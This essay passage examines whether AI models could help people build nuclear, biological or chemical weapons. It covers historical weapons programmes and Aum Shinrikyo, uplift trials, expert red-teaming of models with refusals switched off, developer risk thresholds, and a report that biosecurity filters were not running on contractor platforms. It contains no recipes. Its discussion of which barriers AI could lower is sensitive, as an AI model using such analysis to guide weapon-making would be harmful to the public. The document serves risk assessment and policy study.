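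The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of the earlier fear and partly because of domestic politics. The Soviet Union was now badly behind, and historians often give this as one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. If they are right, the mistaken American fear helped give the Soviet Union good reason to be afraid, which in turn helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

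Some fears lasted much longer on less evidence. Lindsay Rand's doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not* (2023), examines five technologies that the US government pursued: missile defence, hypersonic flight, satellite imagery, psychic "remote viewing" and isomer weapons. She finds that the government often over-invested to hedge against surprise.

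Remote viewing meant asking psychics to describe distant places. American intelligence agencies became interested after they identified a Soviet facility in 1969 that was supposedly investigating "black magic", and they funded research from 1972 until 1995. In a 1975 review, the CIA concluded that one psychic's attempt to describe a Soviet test site had failed. The agencies kept funding the research anyway, as officials reasoned that the method was cheap, that nobody could detect it, and that there was no known defence against it.

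The isomer weapon had some basis in physics. The nucleus of one form of hafnium stores energy and releases it slowly as gamma rays, with a half-life of 31 years. Each nucleus holds about 2.5 million electronvolts, an eightieth of what a splitting uranium nucleus gives off, but far more per atom than any chemical explosive. A bomb would have to trigger the release all at once. In 1999 a team reported that it had sped up the release with a used dental X-ray machine. Nobody could reproduce this, and JASON, a panel of scientific advisers, had already found no credible case for such a weapon.

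DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, kept funding the work, partly because the Russians might be doing the same. When it had to cut the programme from $30 million to $7 million, it dropped the scientist whose job was to check the results.

Neither programme cost much by military standards, and Rand finds very little sign that isomer research affected any other country's behaviour. But both show that a fear of falling behind can last long after the evidence has failed, especially when secrecy keeps critics out. Missile defence and hypersonics are more serious examples of the harm, because she finds that Russia and China reacted to the American programmes. In her satellite case, by contrast, the Corona programme had modest aims, used technology that was nearly ready, and did better than expected.

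Worry has sometimes been justified. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. American weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test, but according to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials would not believe it until they saw more evidence. Soviet leaders were also right to fear for their early missile submarines. Quieter boats and the move to bastions made the Soviet deterrent safer without making anyone quicker to launch.

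These cases don't show how often such fears are justified. Rand chose hers to illustrate a way of analysing technology, and all five are American. Physical evidence corrected a mistaken belief fairly quickly in both 1949 (a paper filter) and 1961 (satellite photographs), but these kinds of evidence will not reveal what an AI model can do.

### Has AI changed nuclear posture yet?

Governments are putting AI into their nuclear command systems. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the United States would use AI to improve awareness and to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". His testimony shows that the military finds AI useful, but not that anyone has changed a war plan because of what a rival's AI might do.

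Several countries have taken steps that a state afraid of losing its deterrent might take, but these steps can be explained without AI. China has built hundreds of silos and an early-warning system, which would make sense even if it feared only accurate American missiles. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, a threat that fits its old fear of losing its leadership. Russia's Poseidon torpedo first appeared on television in 2015, apparently in a deliberate leak made to look accidental. Geist and Lohn read it as a response to American missile defences and to weapons that could destroy Russia's forces. Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon, which shows how a weapon meant to protect one state's deterrent can frighten other states.

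The evidence about beliefs is somewhat better. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China both appeared to think the United States was trying to use AI against their nuclear forces, and that Russian military journals were full of argument about how vulnerable Russia was. This evidence of worry predates the current AI race, and it doesn't show how much the worry affected what either country built.

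The more extreme reactions are still predictions or proposals. Some American analysts have called for an AI-enabled "dead hand", but the United States and China have both promised more than once to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. Russia has been vaguer, and reportedly keeps its Perimeter system. The Modern War Institute article leaves open whether Golden Dome will push America's rivals towards more automation. Wider launch authority and attacks on data centres to stop superintelligence also appear in this literature as things states might do.

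Outsiders could easily miss the early stages of a change in who may launch nuclear weapons, and when, because such orders are among a government's most closely guarded secrets. A state that had begun to doubt that its submarines could stay hidden would also have good reason to hide this, since admitting it would tell its rival that searching for them was worth the money.

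## What weapons knowledge is, and what else a weapon needs

So far the danger has come mainly from states that already have nuclear weapons. Jim Mitre's "malicious mentor" would help people who have no weapon of mass destruction and don't know how to make one. How much it could do for them depends on what else they lack. A weapon maker needs four things:

1. published information, such as textbooks and scientific papers
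2. tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from one another
3. materials and equipment
4. an organisation that can manage the work and keep it secret

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter a great deal for AI because they cover skills, such as riding a bicycle, that nobody learns from written instructions, however good. A laboratory trick that simply hasn't been written down stops being tacit once someone records it, and software can then pass it on.

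Suppose a group has an 80 per cent chance of finding the information it needs, a 10 per cent chance of acquiring the skill, a 50 per cent chance of getting the materials and a 30 per cent chance of staying organised and undiscovered. If these chances are independent, its overall chance of success is 1.2 per cent. An AI that guaranteed it the information would raise this only to 1.5 per cent, while one that raised its chance of acquiring the skill to 30 per cent would triple it to 3.6 per cent. If the materials were almost impossible to get, even the tripled chance would be tiny.

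### A bomb design from the library

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know what the next country to seek a bomb could manage. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified records (2025).

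The committee supervising the physicists communicated with them only in writing, so nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised. After about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, later told one of the physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

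This is strong evidence that published information and a good scientific training were enough for a basic design, even before the internet. It doesn't show that anyone could have done it, because the three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and could use Livermore's computers. When someone asked Frank whether any three physicists would have succeeded, he suggested not.

Nobody built their bomb, either. According to the records, the major expense would have been producing the plutonium, which required plants costing about $60 million at the prices of the time and several hundred staff. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Treaties and politics explain some of the difference, but there would probably be more nuclear powers if designing a bomb had been the main obstacle.

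### Copying a bomb that already exists

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used history and the recollections of weapons designers to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that making nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that if a generation of designers died without successors, the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". People could make them again, but doing so would be more like inventing them than copying them.

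Their best-known example is the Soviet Union. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was working on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Soviet scientists tried to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

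The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. Nobody can say how much of the four years went into that effort and how much into learning skills.

Pakistan is a better test because, according to press reports, China gave it blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium to make two in 1982. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis judges that this hardly sped Pakistan up. If the reports are true, Pakistan had the information and the material but still had to learn how to build a bomb.

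Dennis's other example is Livermore itself. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its staff could read everything the older laboratory at Los Alamos had written, but their first two bombs failed. One did not knock over the tower it stood on. Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials, though, so it might have done better by copying an existing design.

These findings don't really contradict the Nth Country Experiment. The three physicists showed that outsiders could produce a credible design on paper, while most of the failures and delays came when people tried to make something. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. Dennis seems about right to call a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" that makes a programme fail more often early on, cost more and take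 longer, but probably does not stop it.

### Weapons made from living things

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, concluded that expertise is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon after she and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes. Many officials have called such weapons easy to make because they need no rare material like plutonium, and laboratories buy much of the necessary equipment for ordinary research. She thinks these officials have wrongly borrowed reasoning that suits nuclear weapons, where controlling the material is the main way to stop someone from building one.

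*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, gives two examples of how long it takes to learn weapons work. The Soviet Union staffed a new centre called Vector with some of its best virologists, who needed about five years to learn it even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American programme told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they took about two decades to feel they knew enough. Living organisms react to small changes in their surroundings and handling, and skill with one organism is not much help with another. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever really succeeded, and even their success was limited.

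A third example is a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that had to produce an anthrax weapon designed by scientists in Russia. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the factory received samples and extensive instructions but needed five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

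State programmes may be a poor guide to what a small group would need. States wanted weapons that an army could produce in bulk and rely on, but a terrorist could settle for something much cruder, particularly if the disease spread by itself. However, the Soviet and American programmes had resources and expert staff that no terrorist group has come close to matching.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, adds that success depends on how managers organise the work, and that secrecy makes this harder. A secret programme must restrict who talks to whom, so people cannot easily learn from colleagues' mistakes. She finds the same problems in South Africa's small programme and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

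### Aum Shinrikyo's mixed record

Aum tried harder than any other known group outside government to make biological weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and around two dozen properties in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on insiders' testimony. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) summarises an earlier edition.

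In 1990 the cult sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks outside Japan's parliament and at several other places. In 1993 it sprayed what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings. None of these attacks is known to have made anyone ill. One member nearly drowned after falling into a production tank and showed no signs of illness. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either organism, and would probably have failed at a later stage even if it had.

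Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons did work. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* counts three indiscriminate releases of the nerve agent sarin. The first, in March 1994, failed because the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. The second killed seven people in Matsumoto that June. The third, on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killed 13 and injured more than 5,500.

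At the launch of the study in 2011, Richard Danzig said that bacteria require "a hands-on feel", while appropriately trained people can follow a recipe for chemicals (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of Aum's biological work had studied virology at doctoral level but was not used to working with bacteria.

The cult had other problems besides a shortage of skill. Its members tested the supposed toxin on mice, saw no effect and sprayed it anyway. They avoided legitimate suppliers of organisms, presumably for fear that the police would trace an order. In 1990 the police, who did not know about the cult's weapons facilities, arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled the facilities.

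Aum's failure is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than people sometimes suggest. Aum was a single, unusually erratic group that also looked into earthquake machines and bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. Bleek attributes the failure about equally to the group's bungling and the difficulty of the task. If such a project had an even chance of success, one failure would be no surprise.

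After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point finds that terrorists produced only relatively crude weapons in the two decades after 2003. This may be because better weapons are hard to make, or because few groups have seriously tried.

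### The main obstacle for each kind of weapon

| Requirement | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published information | Enough for a credible basic design by 1967 | Plentiful, because medicine needs much of it | Plentiful, and trained people can largely follow it |
| Tacit knowledge | Its absence slows a programme | **Main obstacle** | Matters less in making the agent than in spreading it |
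| Materials and equipment | **Main obstacle:** plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Many have ordinary uses and are on sale | **Main obstacle:** restricted ingredients, and equipment that works |
| Organisation | Hundreds of people or more, so it is hard to hide | A small team may be enough, but secrecy hampers learning | Aum managed with about a dozen leaders and many helpers |

The chemical column is the least certain, because it rests heavily on Aum, which had more money than most terrorist groups. The table suggests that a mentor who supplied only knowledge would matter most for biological weapons and least for nuclear ones.

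### What a malicious mentor could teach

People who worry about AI think it can increasingly look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, as a good supervisor can and a textbook can't. As early as 2023, Sandbrink suggested in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models might remove some of the barriers that held back past biological weapons programmes.

There is now evidence that AI can do the talking part of this job well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models can give tailored advice over video and audio as someone works. It cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model that stronger ones have since overtaken, outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

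OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a narrower test of "tacit knowledge", using multiple-choice questions whose answers should be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. Every model tested scored above 63 per cent, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80 per cent that experts reached as a group. So the models have picked up many tips that people used to learn mainly from colleagues, though a multiple-choice test can cover only knowledge that can be written down.

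Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that troubleshooting advice doesn't replace tacit knowledge. A beginner can't tell when the advice is wrong, and even perfect advice doesn't give anyone manual skill or adapt a procedure to the local water and equipment. She adds that some expertise is spread across a team, and no single member could explain all of it.

Her first objection will weaken if models make fewer mistakes. The second is stronger, and Stepnogorsk suggests how far it applies. Visiting experts succeeded there where instructions had failed, so an AI that could do what the experts did would be a real help. But even with their help, the factory needed three years of experiments. A mentor might reduce the number of experiments by suggesting better ones, but somebody would still have to carry them out.

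Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier. They argue that people can put most of what such projects require into words, and they report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus, with polio as the test case. Their evidence consists of conversations with the models, which show that the advice was good but not that a beginner could have used it. They also rely on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemistry. The case is impressive, but Danzig would expect written recipes to work best in chemistry. Bleek notes that the manifesto of Anders Breivik, evidently the same man, also advocated biological weapons, but that there is no evidence he ever obtained any.

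AI may also learn skills that experts have never described. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can study experts' decisions, work out the unspoken rules behind them and explain those rules to novices. This requires records of experts at work, which are plentiful for ordinary biology but probably scarce for biological weapons, since the American programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, and both were secret.

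Better equipment can also remove the need for a skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. In many laboratories, only one technician with "golden hands" could once make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Work that caused delays in the past would therefore probably take less time today, with or without AI.

A mentor can probably replace a good deal of ordinary laboratory supervision, but much less of the experience specific to weapons. If so, the person who gains most is someone with laboratory training who lacks one speciality, like Aum's virologist, rather than the complete beginner in Mitre's warning. Even with a mentor, the virologist would have had to persuade the cult's leaders to listen, and they had already ignored the results of tests on mice.

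AI might help more with secrecy, by letting fewer people do the work. If each member has a 5 per cent chance per year of exposing the group, a group of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of being exposed within a year, and a group of three has a 14 per cent chance. But the smaller group would have fewer people for manual work, and unless it ran a model on its own computers, it would leave a record of its questions with an AI company.

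### Could AI shorten a state's path to the bomb?

For a state that has no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, help with bomb design may save no time. Suppose it needs eight years to produce the material and three to design and engineer the weapon, and it does both at once. If AI cuts the three years to one, the bomb still takes eight years. If the state already has the material, perhaps from a civil nuclear industry, the same help brings the bomb two years closer.

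AI could also speed up production of the material, because that takes skill as well as money. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Iraq was among the most successful buyers of foreign equipment but still needed time to learn to run it. An AI adviser might shorten that time. A state would still have to build the plants, find the raw uranium and employ hundreds of people, all of which foreign intelligence agencies look for. American intelligence followed even South Africa's small secret programme in reasonable detail.

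More advanced weapons would be harder for AI to help with. The Nth Country physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test. American designers use simulation software, but Dennis reports that 10 to 30 per cent of American nuclear tests served to check its predictions, and a new nuclear state's AI would not have those results.

No state is known to have built a bomb with AI's help, so all this is inferred from older programmes. The most plausible effect of AI is less warning time. Dennis values the slowness of learning because it gives other governments time for diplomacy and sanctions, and they would have less time if a state learned faster.

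### Why retaliation deters states better than small groups

Deterrence by retaliation works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. A new nuclear state would be dangerous, but other countries could threaten it with retaliation because it has a government and cities in known locations. A small group may have nothing to lose, and its victim may be unable to identify it.

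Aum had property and thousands of members to lose, but its leader had come to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. Threatening such people with destruction achieves little. Nobody identified the cult in time to stop it from attacking Tokyo nine months after it released sarin in Matsumoto. The police had collected samples in 1993, when neighbours complained about the smell of the supposed anthrax, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. Later analysis closely matched the cult's anthrax to a strain held by a Japanese university.

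A weapon may be easier to trace when few suppliers could have provided it. If terrorists exploded a nuclear bomb, investigators would have a short list of states that could have produced the material, and fear of being identified gives those states a reason to guard it. The source of a disease would be much harder to trace, because many laboratories hold dangerous organisms and some of these organisms occur in nature. An outbreak might not look like an attack at first.

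Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to deter states and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. This division is sensible but not absolute, because small groups do respond to the fear of being caught. The prospect of discovery hindered Aum more than any threat of punishment afterwards. It gave up its easiest sources of organisms to avoid leaving a trail, and in 1990 it dismantled its own facilities because it feared a police raid, although the police were not planning one.

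## Measuring how much AI helps a would-be weapon maker

To measure uplift, researchers compare how well people do with AI to how well the same people would do without it. If 5 people in 100 finish a task using the internet and 10 in 100 finish it using the internet and AI, then AI has doubled their chance of success, or raised it by five percentage points. These two descriptions can leave very different impressions. An increase from one in a million to two in a million is also a doubling, but it hardly matters unless a great many people try.

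The measured benefit of AI also depends on what resources the comparison group has. AI will look more useful if that group has only a library than if it has a search engine, instructional videos and a patient colleague. The choice of participants matters too, since a model that is no use to a beginner may save a trained virologist months of work.

The number of successful attackers depends on how many people try and on each person's chance of success. AI might lead more people to try by making the project look feasible, but experiments can't measure this effect because researchers recruit the participants.

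### Tests outside the laboratory

The cheapest method is to give the model an exam, but whether it does better or worse than experts can depend on the exam. In July 2025 OpenAI published a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. Every model in the comparison beat the average human score of 40 per cent on 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. But on 108 questions about mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures, none of them reached 42 per cent, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates.

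A model with web access may also look up the answer. The exam then no longer tests reasoning, and the score is a worse measure of uplift, because people without AI could have found the same page.

An exam taken by a model alone measures the model's ability, so its uplift to people has to be guessed. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds usually did one task each. The novices were about four times as accurate with AI (mostly models from 2025) as without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.6 to 6.9.

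Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that both groups took. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge the quality of that help. OpenAI invited seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that would not refuse their requests. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. They also found errors in its answers that could set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

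Red-teamers can ask an AI about real weapons, which no responsible researcher would let volunteers build. But they have to imagine what a less expert user would do with the answers, and seven opinions are a small sample.

Planning exercises test people with less expertise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

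Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found notable uplift. But in groups this small, one unusually good planner can change the result. Graders also can't tell whether the person who wrote a good plan could carry it out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A laboratory trial with harmless materials can answer part of that question. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that used a harmless virus and together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

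The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. After that, they were taught only laboratory safety. They received a goal for each task and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

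Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Both are good protections against wishful thinking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

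| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.15 |
| Core tasks, forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
| Core tasks, result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |

AI helped most with growing cells, where participants could follow step-by-step instructions. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. This evidence is modest because the researchers compared several tasks, and one might look significant by chance.

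Assembling DNA went worse. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although people with AI placed their first orders sooner, they were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

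However, when Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, which is too few for the main result to show that AI made no difference. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8 per cent and AI would have appeared to help.

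The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced people's chances of success by about three quarters, left them unchanged or more than doubled them. If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6 per cent, the AI group's could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 17 per cent.

If AI doubled the chance of success from 4 to 8 per cent, the AI group in a trial of this size would still have fewer successes than the internet group about one time in ten. The result is therefore some evidence against a doubling, but it is far from ruling one out. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 12 per cent, researchers would need about 360 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36 per cent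 chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at 86 per cent.

This estimate uses more of the evidence, but the researchers chose the analysis post hoc, after the main one had proved uninformative. It also applies only to single tasks. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gives a ratio of only 1.32, well below the roughly 2.7 obtained by cubing 1.4. This is presumably because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

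The data are consistent with a ratio of 1, which would mean that AI had changed nothing, and with a ratio of 2.6, which would worry anyone responsible for preventing attacks. So the trial doesn't show that AI is harmless or that it is dangerous.

Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed to complete the core tasks, so the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary students into competent virologists in eight weeks. However, the sessions totaled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and a determined group could spend years.

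### Do the tests exaggerate the danger or understate it?

Sceptics can point out that people predicted this trial's result badly. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. On average, the respondents expected AI to more than double the success rate. AI's high exam scores had apparently led them to overestimate its usefulness.

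Real weapon makers would also face obstacles that the volunteers did not. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so someone who succeeded in the trial might still be unable to set up a laboratory. They also let the volunteers do the tasks separately rather than as one project.

The opposite criticism is that the volunteers got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often do better alone than when people use them suggests that people have much to learn about using them, so uplift could increase even if the models don't improve. But the people who used AI most in the laboratory trial were not clearly better at growing cells, so using it more may not be enough to increase uplift.

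Developers have also replaced the tested models several times since then with much better ones, so the 2025 result is not a measure of current AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. As of early October 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public.

Novices may be the wrong people to study, because a trial of them would miss most of the benefit a model can give people who know how to test its ideas. OpenAI worked with a biosecurity company, Red Queen Bio, to see whether GPT-5 could improve a harmless procedure for copying DNA. Over several rounds of experiments, GPT-5's suggestions made the procedure 79 times as efficient. There was no comparison group, so this does not measure uplift, but it shows that a model can be very useful to people with that skill.

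Sceptics rightly argue that exam scores are a poor substitute for laboratory results. But as their critics point out, a trial of novices using old models is weak evidence of how much new models would help trained people. The lack of evidence about trained people using new models is more worrying, because people with some training, like Aum Shinrikyo's virologist, are the most likely to make a serious attempt at a weapon.

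### What OpenAI and Anthropic concluded

Developers have to decide how to release a model before they have good evidence about how much it would help someone make a weapon. They compare the model with thresholds written in advance, and if it reaches one, it must have stronger safeguards.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent as having reached this threshold, though it said it did "not have definitive evidence" of this. It reasoned that earlier models had come very close and the new one was a little better. Several improvements that might each look minor could together take a model over the threshold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives that model the same rating, with the same reservation.

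The rating also covers chemical weapons, but OpenAI tests mainly for biological ones and uses the results as an indicator for both. This prioritizes the more severe danger but may miss some of the chemical risk, because Aum's experience suggests that trained people can follow written instructions more successfully in chemistry than in biology.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. The first, CB-1, covers any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The second, CB-2, is about new weapons. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

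The two judgements rest on different evidence. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively" treated the same way. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, Anthropic says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model really passes the threshold. It has taken this cautious approach since at least its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, when it strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out that the model provided dangerous uplift. By October 2026 it was applying the CB-1 rating even to its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, based on automated tests alone.

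To assess how much Opus 5.5 could help someone make new weapons, Anthropic relied largely on expert red-teaming. The experts found that the model had trouble producing original ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on summaries of them. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace rare human experts, but still restricted access to some of its abilities in biological research.

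### "Well-resourced threat actors"

Anthropic had been less certain about an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026 it wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before.

The two statements are compatible partly because of how Anthropic words the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such people, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Under the old wording, the June statement looks very much like a finding that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of company policies, notes that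 Anthropic considers the change a clarification.

The new wording has some merit, because red-teamers can at least judge whether a model could replace a particular specialist, whereas almost any good reference tool might "significantly help" a team of experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring every other route. For example, a model might make a team that already has its experts more dangerous by helping it work twice as fast, without replacing anyone.

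### What "precautionary" means and who can check it

When a company gives a model a precautionary rating, it decides to act as though the model has reached a threshold. It has not shown that the model has reached it, but has too little evidence to be comfortable assuming otherwise. Neither the rating nor the lack of proof therefore settles whether AI helps novices make weapons. Whether it is right to act without proof is a separate question, and *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed OpenAI's decision as a significant step.

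Outsiders can check some of this by reading the system cards, repeating the public exams and pointing out weak arguments. Testing the underlying model is much harder. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different safeguards, and the version for general use has extra safeguards for biology. When that version refuses a question, an outsider learns that a safeguard worked, but not what the model could have answered without it.

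Companies sometimes give outside testers more access. OpenAI let eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, use the version of ChatGPT agent that does not refuse requests. During testing, the system apparently changed and began giving quick answers instead of running long searches, and its scores dropped. The testers noticed, but they could not control which system they were testing. SecureBio says it publishes what access it had and never accepts funding that depends on its results, which helps readers judge its independence.

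A critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, calls OpenAI's standard for protecting such models from theft so vague that a claim to meet it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". An auditor with access to the company's systems could check a more precise version of the claim.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone outside the company knowing. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic later searched the records, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the failure, but the public learned of it only because the company chose to do so. Anthropic's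 oversight trust can demand an outside audit of such reports but had not done so.

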